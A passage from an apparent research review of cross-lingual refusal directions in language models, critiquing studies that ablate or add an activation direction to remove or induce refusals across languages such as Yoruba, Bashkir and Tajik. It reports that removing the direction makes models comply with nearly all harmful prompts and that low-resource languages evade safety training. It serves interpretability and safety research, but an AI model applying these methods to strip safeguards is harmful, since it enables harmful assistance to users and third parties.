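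### Removing the English direction

Wang and colleagues ablated the English refusal direction in models from four families (Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2). Compliance with harmful prompts rose substantially in every model and every safety-aligned language, and they describe the effect as nearly perfect. The Gemma result is the most informative because before ablation Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful prompts in every language but Yoruba, so ablation could lower its refusal rate a lot.

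In Yoruba, ablation raised Gemma's compliance from 57% to 87%, or 30 of a possible 43 points. Most of the refusals Gemma still made in Yoruba before ablation therefore also depend on the English direction. The other two models provide less evidence about Yoruba. Llama already complied with 82.9% of the prompts, so ablation could add at most 17 points.

In English, there is good evidence that general damage to the model doesn't alone explain why ablation stops refusals. Removing the direction from Llama-3.1-8B cut its refusal rate from 99% to 2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 68.5 to 68.0. Wang and colleagues also removed two vectors that they call random, though these are difference-in-means candidates from other layers or positions. Removing one left the refusal rate at 100%, and removing the other lowered it to 55%. Both removals hurt the MMLU score more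 than removing the refusal direction did, although two vectors are a small sample.

These checks cover only English. A direction that barely affects English answers could still disrupt Thai or Yoruba ones, and a garbled answer might not count as a refusal after translation. The compliance rate also includes cases in which the model accepts a request but then writes something benign, though Wang and colleagues say these are a relatively small fraction. Their results are strong evidence that refusals depend on the direction, but weaker evidence about how harmful or useful the resulting answers are.

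### Directions from German, Chinese and Thai

Wang and colleagues distinguish the English-centric hypothesis, that the English refusal direction works in other languages, from the stronger, universal hypothesis that refusal directions from different languages are roughly interchangeable. To test the universal hypothesis, they extracted directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and ablated each in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

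With any of the three directions, compliance approached or exceeded 90% in the other safety-aligned languages. In Gemma, it also rose above 90% in Yoruba. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian transferred well too. A good direction therefore doesn't have to come from English, or even from a language in which the model refuses very reliably. In Korean, Llama already complied with 29.2% of harmful prompts before the intervention.

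Refusal directions estimated from Yoruba prompts worked much less well. Removing them had little effect in most languages in Llama and Qwen, but they worked somewhat better in Gemma, which refuses more in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on how well aligned the source language is. The offset formula suggests that the refusal signal in Yoruba is so weak that the estimated direction is mostly noise, and removing it should do little. If so, the models may still use the shared direction in Yoruba, but Yoruba prompts are a poor way to find it. The English direction's effect on Yoruba refusals in Gemma supports this.

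The experiment rules out a separate refusal mechanism for each safety-aligned language. We can't tell from it whether the shared mechanism depends on English, because a model that translated its input into English internally would show the same transfer.

### Adding a direction

Ablation shows that refusals need the direction. To test whether the direction is enough to cause them, Wang and colleagues added the English, German or Thai direction at one layer while the models read harmful prompts. Most compliance rates fell to nearly zero. In Gemma, adding the English direction reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. (The paper variously gives Gemma's starting rate in Yoruba as 56.6%, 57% and 58%.)

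Wang and colleagues see the Yoruba result as a sign that refusal is hard to induce or remove in a language without safety alignment. That seems too strong for Gemma, where ablation removed most of the Yoruba refusals and addition stopped about half of the compliance. The remaining 28% may partly reflect the amount added. If harmful Yoruba prompts start lower along the direction, the same addition leaves more of them below the point at which the model refuses. Aziz and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-7B, lower-resource languages needed a larger addition to reach their peak refusal rate. The later layers may also respond less to the direction when the text is in Yoruba.

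Wang and colleagues don't report how often the model refuses harmless prompts after they add the refusal direction, so a compliance rate of 0% could come from a model that refuses nearly everything. That would still show that the direction causes refusals in many languages, but not that adding it is a usable safety measure.

### Parallel directions and the separation of prompts

To explain the transfer, Wang and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the refusal direction selected for each source language and the difference in means for every other language, at every layer and post-instruction token. The similarities were consistently high and peaked around layer 12 of 32 in Llama, layers 15 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 19 to 23 of 42 in Gemma. These are roughly the middle layers, where translations have similar activations. The directions are therefore approximately parallel,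 although a few dominant dimensions can inflate a cosine, as happened with the negation directions in Gemma-3-4B.

But if all the languages share a direction, why does the model refuse less in some of them? Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, which weakens the refusal signal. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, harmful prompts that the model answered lay between the refused and the harmless ones. As a numerical measure they used the silhouette score. For each prompt, let $a$ be its average distance to other prompts in its own class (harmful or harmless) and $b$ its average distance to prompts in the other class. The score is

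$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over all prompts. It is close to 1 for two tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. At the layer from which they took the refusal direction, they obtained these scores:

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4960 | 0.2182 | 0.2273 | 0.2406 | 0.3165 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3887 | 0.2406 | 0.1958 | 0.2142 | 0.2882 |
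| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3063 | 0.2878 | 0.2831 | 0.2762 | 0.2301 |

English has the highest score in every model, as their explanation predicts, but Yoruba's scores in Llama and Qwen don't fit it. In Llama, Yoruba scores higher than German (0.3165 versus 0.2182), yet the model complies with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The same reversal occurs in Qwen, and Yoruba has the lowest score only in Gemma. Across the eight languages for which the paper gives scores in both Gemma and Qwen, higher scores correlate strongly with lower compliance in Gemma (a rank correlation of −0.81) but only weakly in Qwen (about −0.2).

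Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful Yoruba prompts form a cluster that is compact but poorly separated from the harmless one. They may be right, but then the silhouette score doesn't measure the kind of separation their explanation depends on.

There are two reasons to expect it not to. The score uses distances in all dimensions, most of which may have nothing to do with refusal. Like the retained component, it also stays the same when both classes shift equally, so it would not show whether all Yoruba prompts are lower along the refusal direction. A better test of the explanation would compare prompts' positions along the refusal direction with the level at which the model starts refusing.

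The results also vary between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, Ivanova measured a silhouette score of 0.085 for Yoruba, compared with 0.356 for English, and found that the Yoruba direction differed substantially from the English one. So the parallel directions and Yoruba's surprisingly good separation do not generalize, even within the Qwen2.5 family.

Wang and colleagues have better evidence from another intervention. For each of six languages, they computed the average difference between the harmful prompts that the model answered and those it refused. Subtracting this difference from the answered prompts lowered compliance from 100% to between 0% and 25%. Adding it to the refused prompts raised compliance from 0% to between 20% and 100%, with the largest effects in Llama. Some of these figures probably rest on few examples, since Gemma answered only about eight of the 572 harmful German test prompts.

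This shows that the harmful prompts the model doesn't refuse lack something that the refused ones have, and that adding it usually restores the refusal. The vector is based only on whether prompts were refused, so it doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and failed to act on it. Yoruba, whose results most need explaining, is not among the six languages.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they study the layer where refusal is triggered, which comes after the recognition of harm. Evidence from a newer model suggests that the distinction between the two matters. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. They found that its English harm direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those of five Indian languages. However, the harm directions were almost perpendicular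 to the later change in activations that accompanies refusal.

### What "universal" covers

The paper's title limits its claim to safety-aligned languages, and the causal evidence for those languages is strong. In each of the three models that Wang and colleagues tested most closely, directions from several languages removed most refusals in all 13 safety-aligned languages. They also state in the abstract that the transfer holds for directions from any safety-aligned language, which goes somewhat beyond the few source languages they report.

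In the body of the paper, Wang and colleagues extend the claim to every script, language type and resource level. The dataset supports the claim better for scripts and language types than for resource levels, for the reason Ivanova gives. Wang and colleagues caution that the findings may not extend to languages with extremely little training data, and Ivanova's tests on Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik gave mixed results.

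The restriction to safety-aligned languages is partly due to the method. If a model rarely refuses harmful requests in a language, poor results could mean that the direction is absent in that language, or only that the measurements are weak.

A model with a universal refusal direction can still fail to refuse most harmful requests in some languages. In Yoruba, for example, the English direction can control whatever refusals a model produces, but the model refuses only 17% of harmful requests. The experiments also don't cover requests that originate in other languages, because every prompt is a translation from English. A request that is harmful only because of local law, politics or slang might activate the shared direction less strongly, or not at all.

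Even in English, "the" refusal direction is a simplification, because Joad and colleagues found several geometrically distinct directions that have nearly the same effect when added. The cross-lingual experiments show that a direction found in one language is effective in others. This could be true even if the model has other refusal directions or the direction differs between languages.

### The same test in a diffusion model

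All the models in Wang's experiments write one token after another. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which instead starts with an answer made of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps. Each token can depend on those after it as well as those before. The model's training data is mainly English, Chinese and code.

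A refusal direction extracted from English prompts was removed at every layer, token and step while the model answered 100 harmful prompts in Chinese. This lowered the share of answers that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, rated free of harmful content from 99% to 31%. Removing a Chinese direction while the model answered English prompts lowered the share from 100% to 9%. Removing the English direction lowered it to 16% on English prompts, so the Chinese direction was at least about as effective there as the English one.

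Refusals as measured by stock phrases fell from 97% to 1% on Chinese prompts and from 86% to 3% on English ones. These figures are less reliable because the published list contains only English phrases and the two starting rates may be swapped. The paper elsewhere reports a 97% rate for English prompts without any intervention. The drop is large either way, and it is consistent with the classifier results.

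This is useful corroboration because it shows that cross-lingual transfer isn't limited to models that write from left to right. It also bears on whether the shared representation is English. When Shnaidman and colleagues decoded LLaDA's intermediate layers with the logit lens, a high share of the most likely tokens were Chinese, even when the prompt was in English. Transfer in this model works both from English to Chinese and from Chinese to English. But these are LLaDA's two main languages, so the test doesn't show whether transfer works in low-resource languages.

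Shnaidman and colleagues also applied LLaDA's direction to Llama-3-8B, an ordinary left-to-right model, with no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that the two architectures represent refusal differently. This evidence may be weaker than they suggest, because the direction might have transferred after a rotation, as activations did between the separately trained single-language models. Languages within one model necessarily share the same axes, which makes transfer between them much easier.

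### Single features that don't transfer

A direction can keep its effect in another language even if its components change. Researchers study these components with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. Each feature ideally represents one recognisable property.

In Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small model, some features that are associated with refusal on English prompts lose this association in Japanese, Spanish and Dutch. In the clearest case, stronger activation of one feature predicted refusal in English (a logistic coefficient of +0.98, p = 0.014) but answering in Japanese (−0.79). If individual features change meaning this much between languages, a monitor built on an English refusal feature could fail in Japanese or even predict the opposite of what the model does.

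However, the evidence for a real change of meaning is weak. The autoencoder has about 16,000 features, and even if none were related to refusal, up to about 200 would reach p = 0.014 in English by chance. Features selected for a strong association in one sample usually show a weaker one in the next, and some change sign, regardless of language. The labels may also be less accurate in Japanese, because they were based on the first 30 tokens of each answer and a polite Japanese refusal may not say "no" until later.

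In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, a larger study, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) found a related pattern in the same three models that Wang and colleagues examined most closely. They gave the models potentially harmful questions in eight languages and labelled each answer as harmful or harmless. For every language and layer, they picked the five features most associated with harmful answers and the five most associated with harmless ones. They then compared pairs of languages by measuring what share of all the features on their two lists appeared on both.

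In the last third of the layers, English shared almost no features with the other languages. The overlap was at most 0.033 in Llama, 0.042 in Gemma and 0.125 in Qwen. Two lists of five features that have one in common overlap by 0.11, so in most of these layers in Llama and Gemma, English shared none. By contrast, the overlap between Arabic and Russian reached 0.515 in Qwen for features associated with harmful answers. Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that the universality of safety alignment depends on the model, and question whether transfer from English has a sound geometric basis.

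That does not necessarily contradict ablation results in which the English direction works almost everywhere, because the two studies measure different things. Wang's directions contrast harmful requests with harmless ones, whereas these features distinguish harmful from harmless answers to questions that are nearly all risky. A list of five features can also change completely when many features carry similar information, even if their combined effect stays the same. In Llama and Gemma, languages shared the most features in the middle third of the layers, where Wang and colleagues also found the most similar refusal directions, so low overlap near the output is compatible with a shared direction in earlier layers.

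When Upadhyaya and Sikdar switched off the five Hindi features most associated with harmful answers, all three models gave fewer harmful answers to Hindi prompts, but Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their answers in Hindi. In those two models, the harm features had cosines of 0.52 and 0.54 with the features that identify Hindi, compared with 0.04 in Gemma, which kept answering in Hindi. Wang and colleagues translated all answers into English before judging them, so their compliance rates would not show whether a model that stopped refusing had also switched languages.

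## Refusal directions in languages with little safety training

Wang and colleagues tested only one language with little safety training, Yoruba, and its results may not be typical. Ivanova therefore translated PolyRefuse into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The low Belarusian rate may be partly due to the language's similarity to Russian. Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian, but this doesn't seem to lower its rate, perhaps because Tajik uses the Cyrillic script.

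Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and she was least confident about Bashkir. As in the Yoruba tests, confused replies to badly translated requests can count as compliance, so the highest rates may overstate how often the model gives harmful help.

### Correcting for a high starting rate

Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 99.8%, but in Bashkir only from 87.9% to 97.7%. The Bashkir increase looks small because compliance was already close to its ceiling of 100%. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the increase by the largest increase possible:

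$$\Delta = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{1 - \text{before}}$$

For Bashkir this gives $(0.977 - 0.879)/(1 - 0.879) = 0.098/0.121 \approx 0.81$. The model refused about 69 of the 572 Bashkir requests before ablation and about 13 after. In Tajik, refusals fell from about 46 to about 5.

Ivanova also took directions from the three new languages and removed each one while the model answered in all four. Her compliance rates give these normalised effects:

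| Source of the direction | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English row is good evidence that the few refusals the model makes in Bashkir and Tajik depend on the same direction as its English refusals. The Belarusian direction also works well in English and Belarusian, but its effect in Bashkir is within sampling error.

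The correction has a cost when the starting rate is high. In Tajik, a single refusal more or less changes the result by about 0.02. The scale is also lopsided, since the highest possible value is 1 but the lowest possible value for Tajik is about −11. The −1.30 for Bashkir therefore looks more dramatic than it is. It comes from a fall in compliance from 87.9% to 72.2%:

$$\frac{0.722 - 0.879}{1 - 0.879} \approx -1.30$$

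Still, this fall is well outside sampling error. Removing the supposed Bashkir refusal direction more than doubled Bashkir refusals, from about 69 to 159. Either the vector is not a refusal direction, or some of the new "refusals" are something else. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) checked answers by hand after steering and found that most apparent refusals from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were statements of uncertainty about the language. Ivanova's larger model may also be expressing uncertainty about Bashkir.

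### Adding the English direction

Addition doesn't have the ceiling problem, because it is meant to lower a compliance rate that starts high. When Ivanova added the English direction, compliance fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Addition eliminated about 53% of the compliance in both Bashkir and Tajik, although she describes the effect as weakest in Tajik. It eliminated a similar share for Yoruba in Gemma-2-9B.

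Removing the English direction stops most refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, but adding it produces refusals for only about half of the prompts that the model had answered. These results are compatible because the two interventions test different prompts. In Bashkir, ablation tests only the 69 requests that the model already refuses, which it may understand unusually well. Addition tests the other 500 or so, including any that are badly translated or that the model barely understands.

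The amount added may also have been too small. Aziz and colleagues had to add more in lower-resource languages, and Ivanova reports only one result per language. Like Wang and colleagues, she doesn't report how often the model refuses harmless prompts, so it may be refusing indiscriminately.

### Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language tested. This is right for most combinations but too strong for three. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian, and removing the Bashkir direction raised it to 43.9% in Belarusian. All three increases are much larger than sampling error. Ivanova counts the Belarusian direction's effect on Tajik (0.56) as successful transfer, but the Tajik direction's effect on Belarusian is larger (0.63).

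The Tajik direction may therefore contain part of the shared refusal direction, or it may just disrupt the model, as one of Wang and colleagues' control vectors seemed to do. Ivanova reports no control vector to test this. These directions are much less effective than the English one.

One possible reason is that the refusal signal lies at different depths in different languages. At layer 30 of the model's 48, only the Belarusian direction is close to the English one. The Bashkir direction is closest to the English one some layers later, and the Tajik direction is closest earlier, at around layers 20 to 25. Ivanova takes this as evidence that the model has a refusal signal in both Bashkir and Tajik, but at a different depth.

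The shifts go in opposite directions, so they don't support the idea that the model generally processes low-resource languages more slowly. The shifts may also be noise, because each peak is the highest of many cosine similarities across layers and token positions, and with noisy vectors the highest value can occur almost anywhere.

It's also unclear whether a shift would explain the weak effects. Ivanova follows a method that tests every layer, so it should find an early or late signal, but she doesn't say which layer she used for Bashkir or Tajik. Layer selection may also work badly in these languages because the model has few refusals to weaken.

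### Could the cause be a shortage of refused prompts?

The weak directions might also be an artefact of the method, which filters out harmful prompts that the model doesn't lean towards refusing and samples 128 of the rest. If the model complies with 90% of harmful prompts in a language, fewer than 128 may remain after filtering.

PolyRefuse has 260 harmful training prompts per language, according to Aziz and colleagues. If the share of these prompts that passes the filter equals the model's refusal rate on the test set, about 196 remain in Belarusian, 31 in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik. This could explain why Belarusian is a good source of refusal directions and the other two are not. It also fits the finding that the Yoruba direction worked best in Gemma, where about 113 Yoruba prompts remain by the same estimate, compared with 68 in Qwen2.5-7B and 44 in Llama.

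To see how much damage a shortage would do, consider the random error in the difference between two means. If individual prompts vary equally in both sets, the length $\tau$ of this error follows

$$\tau^2 \propto \frac{1}{n_H} + \frac{1}{n_N}$$

where $n_H$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. With 128 harmless prompts, reducing the harmful ones from 128 to 31 makes the error 1.6 times as long, and reducing them to 21 makes it 1.9 times as long. Suppose that with 128 prompts in each set the error is half as long as the true direction. The estimate then has a cosine of 0.89 with the true direction. For Bashkir and Tajik, the cosine would fall to 0.78 and 0.73.

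A shortage of this size would make the directions noticeably worse, but it would not by itself explain a cosine of about −0.01 between Bashkir and English. If the shortage were the main cause, Bashkir, which has more refused prompts, should be the better source, but the Tajik direction worked better. More of the gap could be due to a weak signal in these languages, where harmful and harmless prompts are hard to tell apart in the activations. The silhouette scores for this separation are 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir, and the effectiveness of the directions follows the same order.

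Ivanova's paper doesn't settle the question. She writes that she replicated the pipeline, but she doesn't report how many harmful prompts passed the filter or which refusal openings she used for the new languages. The filter checks only the first token of the answer, so if a supposed refusal opening is also a common way to begin an ordinary answer in Bashkir, the filter would keep prompts that the model answers. The overview of the original code, MaiNLP's *Multilingual Refusal*, lists the data splits and commands but doesn't describe the filter.

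One test would be to compute an English direction from only 20 or 30 refused prompts and see whether it still works in other languages. If it does, the shortage of refused prompts is not the main problem. A second test would be to compute the Bashkir direction from all 260 harmful prompts, whether or not the model refuses them. Aziz and colleagues found that directions estimated from low-resource languages classified prompts better as they used more labelled examples, which suggests that noise is part of the problem.

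Ivanova concludes that the refusal direction is universal only among languages in which the model refuses at least fairly often. But if the Bashkir and Tajik directions are mostly noise, as the Yoruba ones may be, she has only found a limit on where researchers can measure the shared direction. This explanation is at least as plausible as a separate refusal mechanism, because ablating the English direction has a strong effect in both Bashkir and Tajik.

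### Literal and localised prompts in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that English safety training hardly transfers to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili inside the model, and that their results refute the idea of a fully universal representation of harm.

Their dataset, LoDNA, also addresses a weakness of PolyRefuse, whose requests are all direct translations from English. They started from Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a model should decline to answer. Native speakers corrected machine translations of these questions to produce literal prompts, then rewrote them the way people in their communities would ask. Some changes were small, as in a Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, where only the word for "fake" changed, from "bandia" to "feki". For Twi, they also adapted some English prompts from a community project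 to a Ghanaian setting.

They then computed one vector for English and two for each African language, one from literal and one from localised prompts. Each is the mean activation of harmful prompts minus the mean of safe prompts in the same language, at the last input token of layer 16. This table gives the retained component, the share of the English vector that the other language's vector recovers, for literal and then localised prompts:

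| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% / 2.4% | −0.6% / −2.9% | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% / 4.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | −7.4% / −7.6% | 27.3% / 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6% / 6.6% | 1.0% / −2.2% | −1.2% / 0.5% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

Only Swahili in Llama is above 10%, and half of the values are negative. A negative value means harmful prompts score lower along the English direction than safe ones.

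These low values come mostly from the angle between the African-language and English vectors, not from a weak signal. The retained component equals the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the two vectors' lengths, so dividing it by the cosine gives that ratio. For the literal prompts, the African-language vectors are 28% to 60% as long as the English ones. If they pointed the same way as the English vector, they would retain 28% to 60% of it.

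Localisation makes little difference by comparison, changing the retained component by at most about 3 percentage points and sometimes increasing it. The literal and localised vectors are very similar, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996, which Oppong and colleagues interpret as a strongly shared refusal direction within each language.

However, this similarity is partly built in, because both vectors subtract the same safe mean. Suppose the two kinds of harmful prompt had nothing in common, so that their means lay a distance $a$ from some central point in perpendicular directions. If the safe mean lies a distance $d$ from that point, perpendicular to both, the cosine between the two vectors is

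$$\cos = \frac{d^2}{a^2 + d^2}$$

With $d = 5a$, the similarity is 0.96, although the vectors share only the safe prompts. Small edits, such as changing "bandia" to "feki", would raise it further. A fairer comparison would subtract literal safe prompts from the literal harmful ones and localised safe prompts from the localised harmful ones.

The models' refusal behaviour is difficult to connect to the geometry of their refusal directions. Across the models, the average probability of a stock refusal phrase was 3.6% for literal Hausa prompts but about 0.2% for each of the other languages, even though Hausa had some of the weakest alignment with English. The published results include no English figure for comparison, and the measure misses refusals that are worded differently. On a different set of prompts, Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili.

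### Why the directions look parallel in one study and unrelated in another

Wang and colleagues found roughly parallel refusal directions across languages in Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the three models that Oppong and colleagues tested. The two studies covered different languages, which may explain most of the difference in their results, but their methods also differ in at least four ways.

The layer may be a reason in Llama, where the similarity that Wang and colleagues measured peaks around layer 12. This is less likely in Qwen, where the similarity peaks across layers 15 to 19, which include layer 16.

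Token position could matter too. Wang and colleagues use the post-instruction tokens. Oppong and colleagues use the "final input token", which is the last token of the template if they applied one and otherwise the last token of the question. Aziz and colleagues also use the final token, and they found that a direction from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in Swahili and Amharic.

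That result conflicts with the negative retained components. If harmful Swahili prompts usually score higher than harmless ones along such a direction, the difference between the two means should normally have a positive component along it. Aziz and colleagues measured Qwen at layer 15, so the layers are nearly the same. The most obvious remaining difference is the choice of prompts, especially the safe ones.

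Aziz and colleagues use translations of the same harmless instructions in every language. Oppong and colleagues take their safe English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, their safe Twi sentences from an English–Twi parallel corpus, and their safe text in the other languages from Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions. Each of their vectors therefore contains the difference between harmful and safe content plus any other differences between the two source datasets, such as length, topic and phrasing. These incidental differences vary by language and don't cancel out.

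A small extension of the offset formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose harm has exactly the same direction and strength in both languages, with length 1, but the English vector also contains an incidental part of length $g$, perpendicular to everything in the other language's vector. The retained component is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + g^2}$$

With $g = 3$ it is 10%, even though the harm signal transfers perfectly. The result can be negative if the incidental parts of the two vectors point in partly opposite directions. The English vector seems to depend on the choice of prompts, since its squared length in Qwen is 325 in the comparison with Swahili but 234 in the comparison with Twi.

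But mismatched safe prompts probably aren't the whole explanation. *Minionese* pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar structure and length. It still finds that, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the harmfulness subspaces of its lowest-resource languages, including Yoruba and Zulu, are at angles of about 85° to 90° to the English one. In these languages and in Swahili, harmful and harmless prompts also score almost the same along the main English refusal direction.

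The angles are hard to interpret. Even high-resource languages such as German and French lie at 40° to 65° to English (cosines of 0.77 to 0.42), yet the English direction controls refusals in those languages almost perfectly. *Minionese* also builds the subspaces from logistic regression weights, which can tilt away from the concept's direction. Its scores along the English direction support Oppong and colleagues better than the angles do, but those scores also show almost no Swahili signal in Llama, the one case where the retained component was substantial.

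Testing the same method on a language where transfer is known to work would help settle this. Oppong and colleagues say that no safety-aligned, moderately resourced control language exists for models of this size. But Arabic would work as a control in Llama-3.1-8B, which refuses most harmful requests in that language. If Arabic also retained less than 10% of the English vector, the method would be at fault.

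Unlike Faruna, Oppong and colleagues made no interventions, so their measurements don't show whether the English direction would cause refusals in these languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, literal Hausa prompts retained only 1% of the English vector. Faruna steered this model with an English direction, which raised its refusal rate for harmful Hausa prompts from 4% to 55%, but the model then also refused half of the harmless ones.

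## Harm that is recognised but not refused

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and still not refused. Aziz and colleagues point out that both failures produce the same answer, so the output alone cannot distinguish them.

In this research, recognising harm means only that the model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts in a way that a direction or a probe can detect. A recognition failure is the absence of such a difference, while an action failure occurs when the model answers a harmful prompt despite the difference.

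### Separate directions for harm and refusal

An action failure, in which a model recognises harm but does not refuse, requires the model to represent harm separately from refusal. If both were a single direction, a harmful request that the model answered would score low on that direction, and no separate signal would show that the model had recognised the harm.

The main evidence that recognising harm and refusing it are separate comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the template's closing tokens. They chose these positions because models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when the closing tokens are missing.

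At each position, they located a cluster of harmful instructions that the model refused and a cluster of harmless ones that it accepted, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. Harmful instructions that the model had accepted were closer to the refused harmful ones at the last instruction token, but closer to the accepted harmless ones at the last prompt token. Harmless instructions that the model had wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern, moving from the accepted harmless cluster to the refused harmful one. So instructions are grouped by content at the earlier position and by what the model is about to do at the later one.

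In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the earlier position and the refusal direction from the later one have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But adding either one makes models refuse harmless instructions, so refusal rates alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request, such as one about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally didn't change it. For harmful requests, reversing the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

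The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, but the result for the refusal direction is less so because "No" is also a typical refusal word. In an online discussion of the paper, Zhao and colleagues say that the refusal direction mostly carries signals for producing refusal tokens. A model steered along it might therefore answer "No" regardless of what its activations indicate about harm.

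They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its harmfulness signal. Training can evidently weaken refusal while leaving recognition of harm intact. *HARC* (2026) also reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions are separable, but it finds that jailbreaks suppress both. It proposes a training method that ties the two together. Whether translation suppresses one or both is a separate question.

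### The case for a recognition failure

Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts were only weakly separated outside English, with the harmful prompts that were answered lying between the refused ones and the harmless ones. This finding supports this explanation, although Yoruba fits it poorly.

Safety training may cause the difference. In *The Hidden Space of Safety*, Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) compared models before and after preference tuning, the training stage that teaches a model which answers people prefer. They used 5,000 sentences per language, half of them toxic, in English, German, Hindi and Chinese. They reduced the last layer's activations to two dimensions and measured how much of the variance lay between the toxic and non-toxic groups. In Llama-2-7B, tuning raised this share from 0.8% to 61.2% in English. It rose by 27 percentage points in German, 20 in Hindi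 and 10 in Chinese.

Other models showed the same general pattern, and in some, tuning even reduced the separation in Hindi. Verma and Bharadwaj also tried a harder dataset, in which the non-toxic sentence often differed from the toxic one by only a word or two. In Llama-2, the toxic and non-toxic sentences stayed apart in English but showed no clear separation in Hindi. A newer paper, *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, likewise attributes safety failures in low-resource languages to harmful prompts whose activations are too close to those of harmless ones.

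This is good evidence that preference tuning reshapes activations much more in English than in the other languages. It is weaker evidence about recognition, because Verma and Bharadwaj measured the last layer, where the model is preparing its output. A separation that appears there after safety training could be the refusal itself. A small gain in Hindi would then be at least as much a sign of weak refusal as of weak recognition. Their projection keeps only the two directions with the most variance, so the 0.8% doesn't mean that the untuned model had no information about toxicity. They also describe all three non-English languages as medium-resource.

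Recognition can also fail at a more basic level, because a model that can't tell what a request is for is unlikely to recognise it as harmful. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that answer using a retrieved web page. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages.

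However, poor comprehension made harmful answers less common. On requests that the small models failed to understand, the rate of harmful answers was 63.8% for the English versions and 53.7% for the lower-resource ones. On requests they understood, the rates were similar (67.9% and 71.0%). So poor comprehension can explain why a model doesn't refuse, but not why it gives competent harmful help in a low-resource language.

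### One direction tested in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues tested the two explanations more directly. They extended PolyRefuse with Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian, Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala, for a total of ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource languages. Then they measured how often three models refused harmful and harmless prompts:

| Model | High-resource: harmful / harmless | Medium-resource: harmful / harmless | Low-resource: harmful / harmless |
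|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% / 0.9% | 74.4% / 2.5% | 28.8% / 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% / 1.7% | 92.5% / 1.6% | 70.3% / 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% / 0.6% | 69.8% / 1.1% | 32.5% / 5.9% |

On average, the models refuse 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Most of the drop is between the medium and low tiers.

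Yoruba is unusual among the low-resource languages. Qwen refuses 43.5% of harmful Yoruba prompts but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals in Yoruba have little to do with whether a prompt is harmful. Excluding Yoruba lowers the average low-resource refusal rate for harmless prompts from 9.9% to 6.5% but doesn't change the rate for harmful ones.

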